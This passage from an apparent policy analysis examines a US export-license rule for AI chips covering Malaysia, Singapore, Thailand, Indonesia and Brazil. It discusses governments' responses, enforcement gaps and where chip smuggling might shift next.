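Import restrictions would put far more pressure on a government. According to The News International, Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit. But many of those chips come from American-owned factories and go to American buyers, who would object. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision also took away the emergency powers that President Trump had used for tariffs, so he would need a different law. Threatening a new license requirement would put little pressure on Malaysia, which is already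 subject to one, although BIS could start refusing licenses. The threat is stronger against countries not yet on the list.

### Malaysia asks for a list

Malaysia had a lot to lose from a dispute, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply with the new restrictions. His ministry also asked the United States for clarification and was looking into alleged reexports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies needed clearer guidance and more support to deal with the licensing requirements.

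By December 1, Malaysia had told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do any business with Megaspeed or its blacklisted affiliates, including hosting them or renting them computing power. This goes further than the permit rule of July 2025, which covered only chips that left or passed through Malaysia. A government that approves data centers can influence whom they serve, and that influence would be very useful to the United States in limiting remote access.

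That day Johari also told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips. He had asked the United States to "give us a list." The News International reports that Malaysian regulators and customs officials lacked complete records of NVIDIA's local data center customers.

Washington may not have had a complete list either, since most earlier sales to Malaysian companies needed no license. For new sales, the license requirement will give BIS the names that Johari asked for, but BIS would still have to share them. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, though the commerce secretary can release information from them in the national interest. An agreement could commit the United States to send Malaysia the buyer, address and quantity for each approved order, and commit Malaysia to report whether the servers arrived and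 stayed. This would probably do more against smuggling than another general promise by Malaysia to cooperate, and it needn't cost either government much money.

In comments on the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips produced by US companies in Malaysia could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition. The rule restricts chips entering Malaysia's data centers, whereas Anwar was talking about chips leaving its factories. He may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, since he referred to existing agreements and negotiations.

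He said more clearly that Malaysia would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He had raised Malaysia's position with President Trump in Manila, and with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

The November rule does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia, so this refusal need not prevent an agreement on smuggling. A dispute over Chinese customers is more likely. The United States might ask Malaysia to require data centers to disclose who owns their tenants, and Malaysia might see this as an attempt to push out Chinese business.

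### Singapore and Washington

On the morning of November 17, Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore was already prosecuting people and companies over server fraud when BIS put it on the list. Its enforcement had evidently not persuaded the United States that American review was unnecessary. This might discourage other governments from spending money on catching smugglers.

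In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step toward keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands." Morrison Foerster encouraged data center operators, chip designers and manufacturers to consider raising their concerns with BIS, particularly about the 12 million TPP limit. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could then revise it.

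### Why these countries?

BIS says that the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Its summary does not give separate evidence for each.

The reason for requiring licenses is fairly clear for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases and are in the region where Megaspeed operated. Indonesia does not appear in those cases. The companies that the United States blacklisted in November included PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. The News International lists the company as Malaysian, which is probably a mistake. If the company is Indonesian, Megaspeed's business there may partly explain why Indonesia was included.

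Brazil's inclusion is surprising. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for not explaining it, and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, which it connects with TikTok and ByteDance. If so, American officials were more worried about a Chinese company using computing power in Brazil than about smugglers there. The exemption for recommender systems might then cover much of what TikTok wants to do at Pecém, but a seller would still need a license to send the chips to Brazil.

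### Where the trade could go next

The five-country requirement makes other countries more attractive to smugglers. Japan is not on the list, although the defendants in the Super Micro case had allegedly used a company there. A Japanese buyer with no Chinese parent company still needs no license. India is not on the list either, and the Carnegie Endowment named it in 2025 as a place where smugglers might go.

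BIS can respond faster than before, because the commerce secretary can add a country without designing a new system. But officials would have to notice the shift. They receive no license applications for ordinary sales to Japan, so the first evidence might be a jump in Japanese server imports or another criminal case, months after the chips had left. Officials might also hesitate to add Japan, because doing so would upset a close ally that is also a major supplier of chipmaking equipment.

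Chinese developers should find it harder to escape the 12 million TPP limit on rented computing by switching countries, since it applies to data centers abroad wherever they are. Those who want to avoid it have more reason to split their work among unconnected providers, hide who owns the customer, or describe a language model as a shopping recommender. Inspectors would not detect any of these by counting chips, and in a country with no agreement they might not be allowed to see the customer records.
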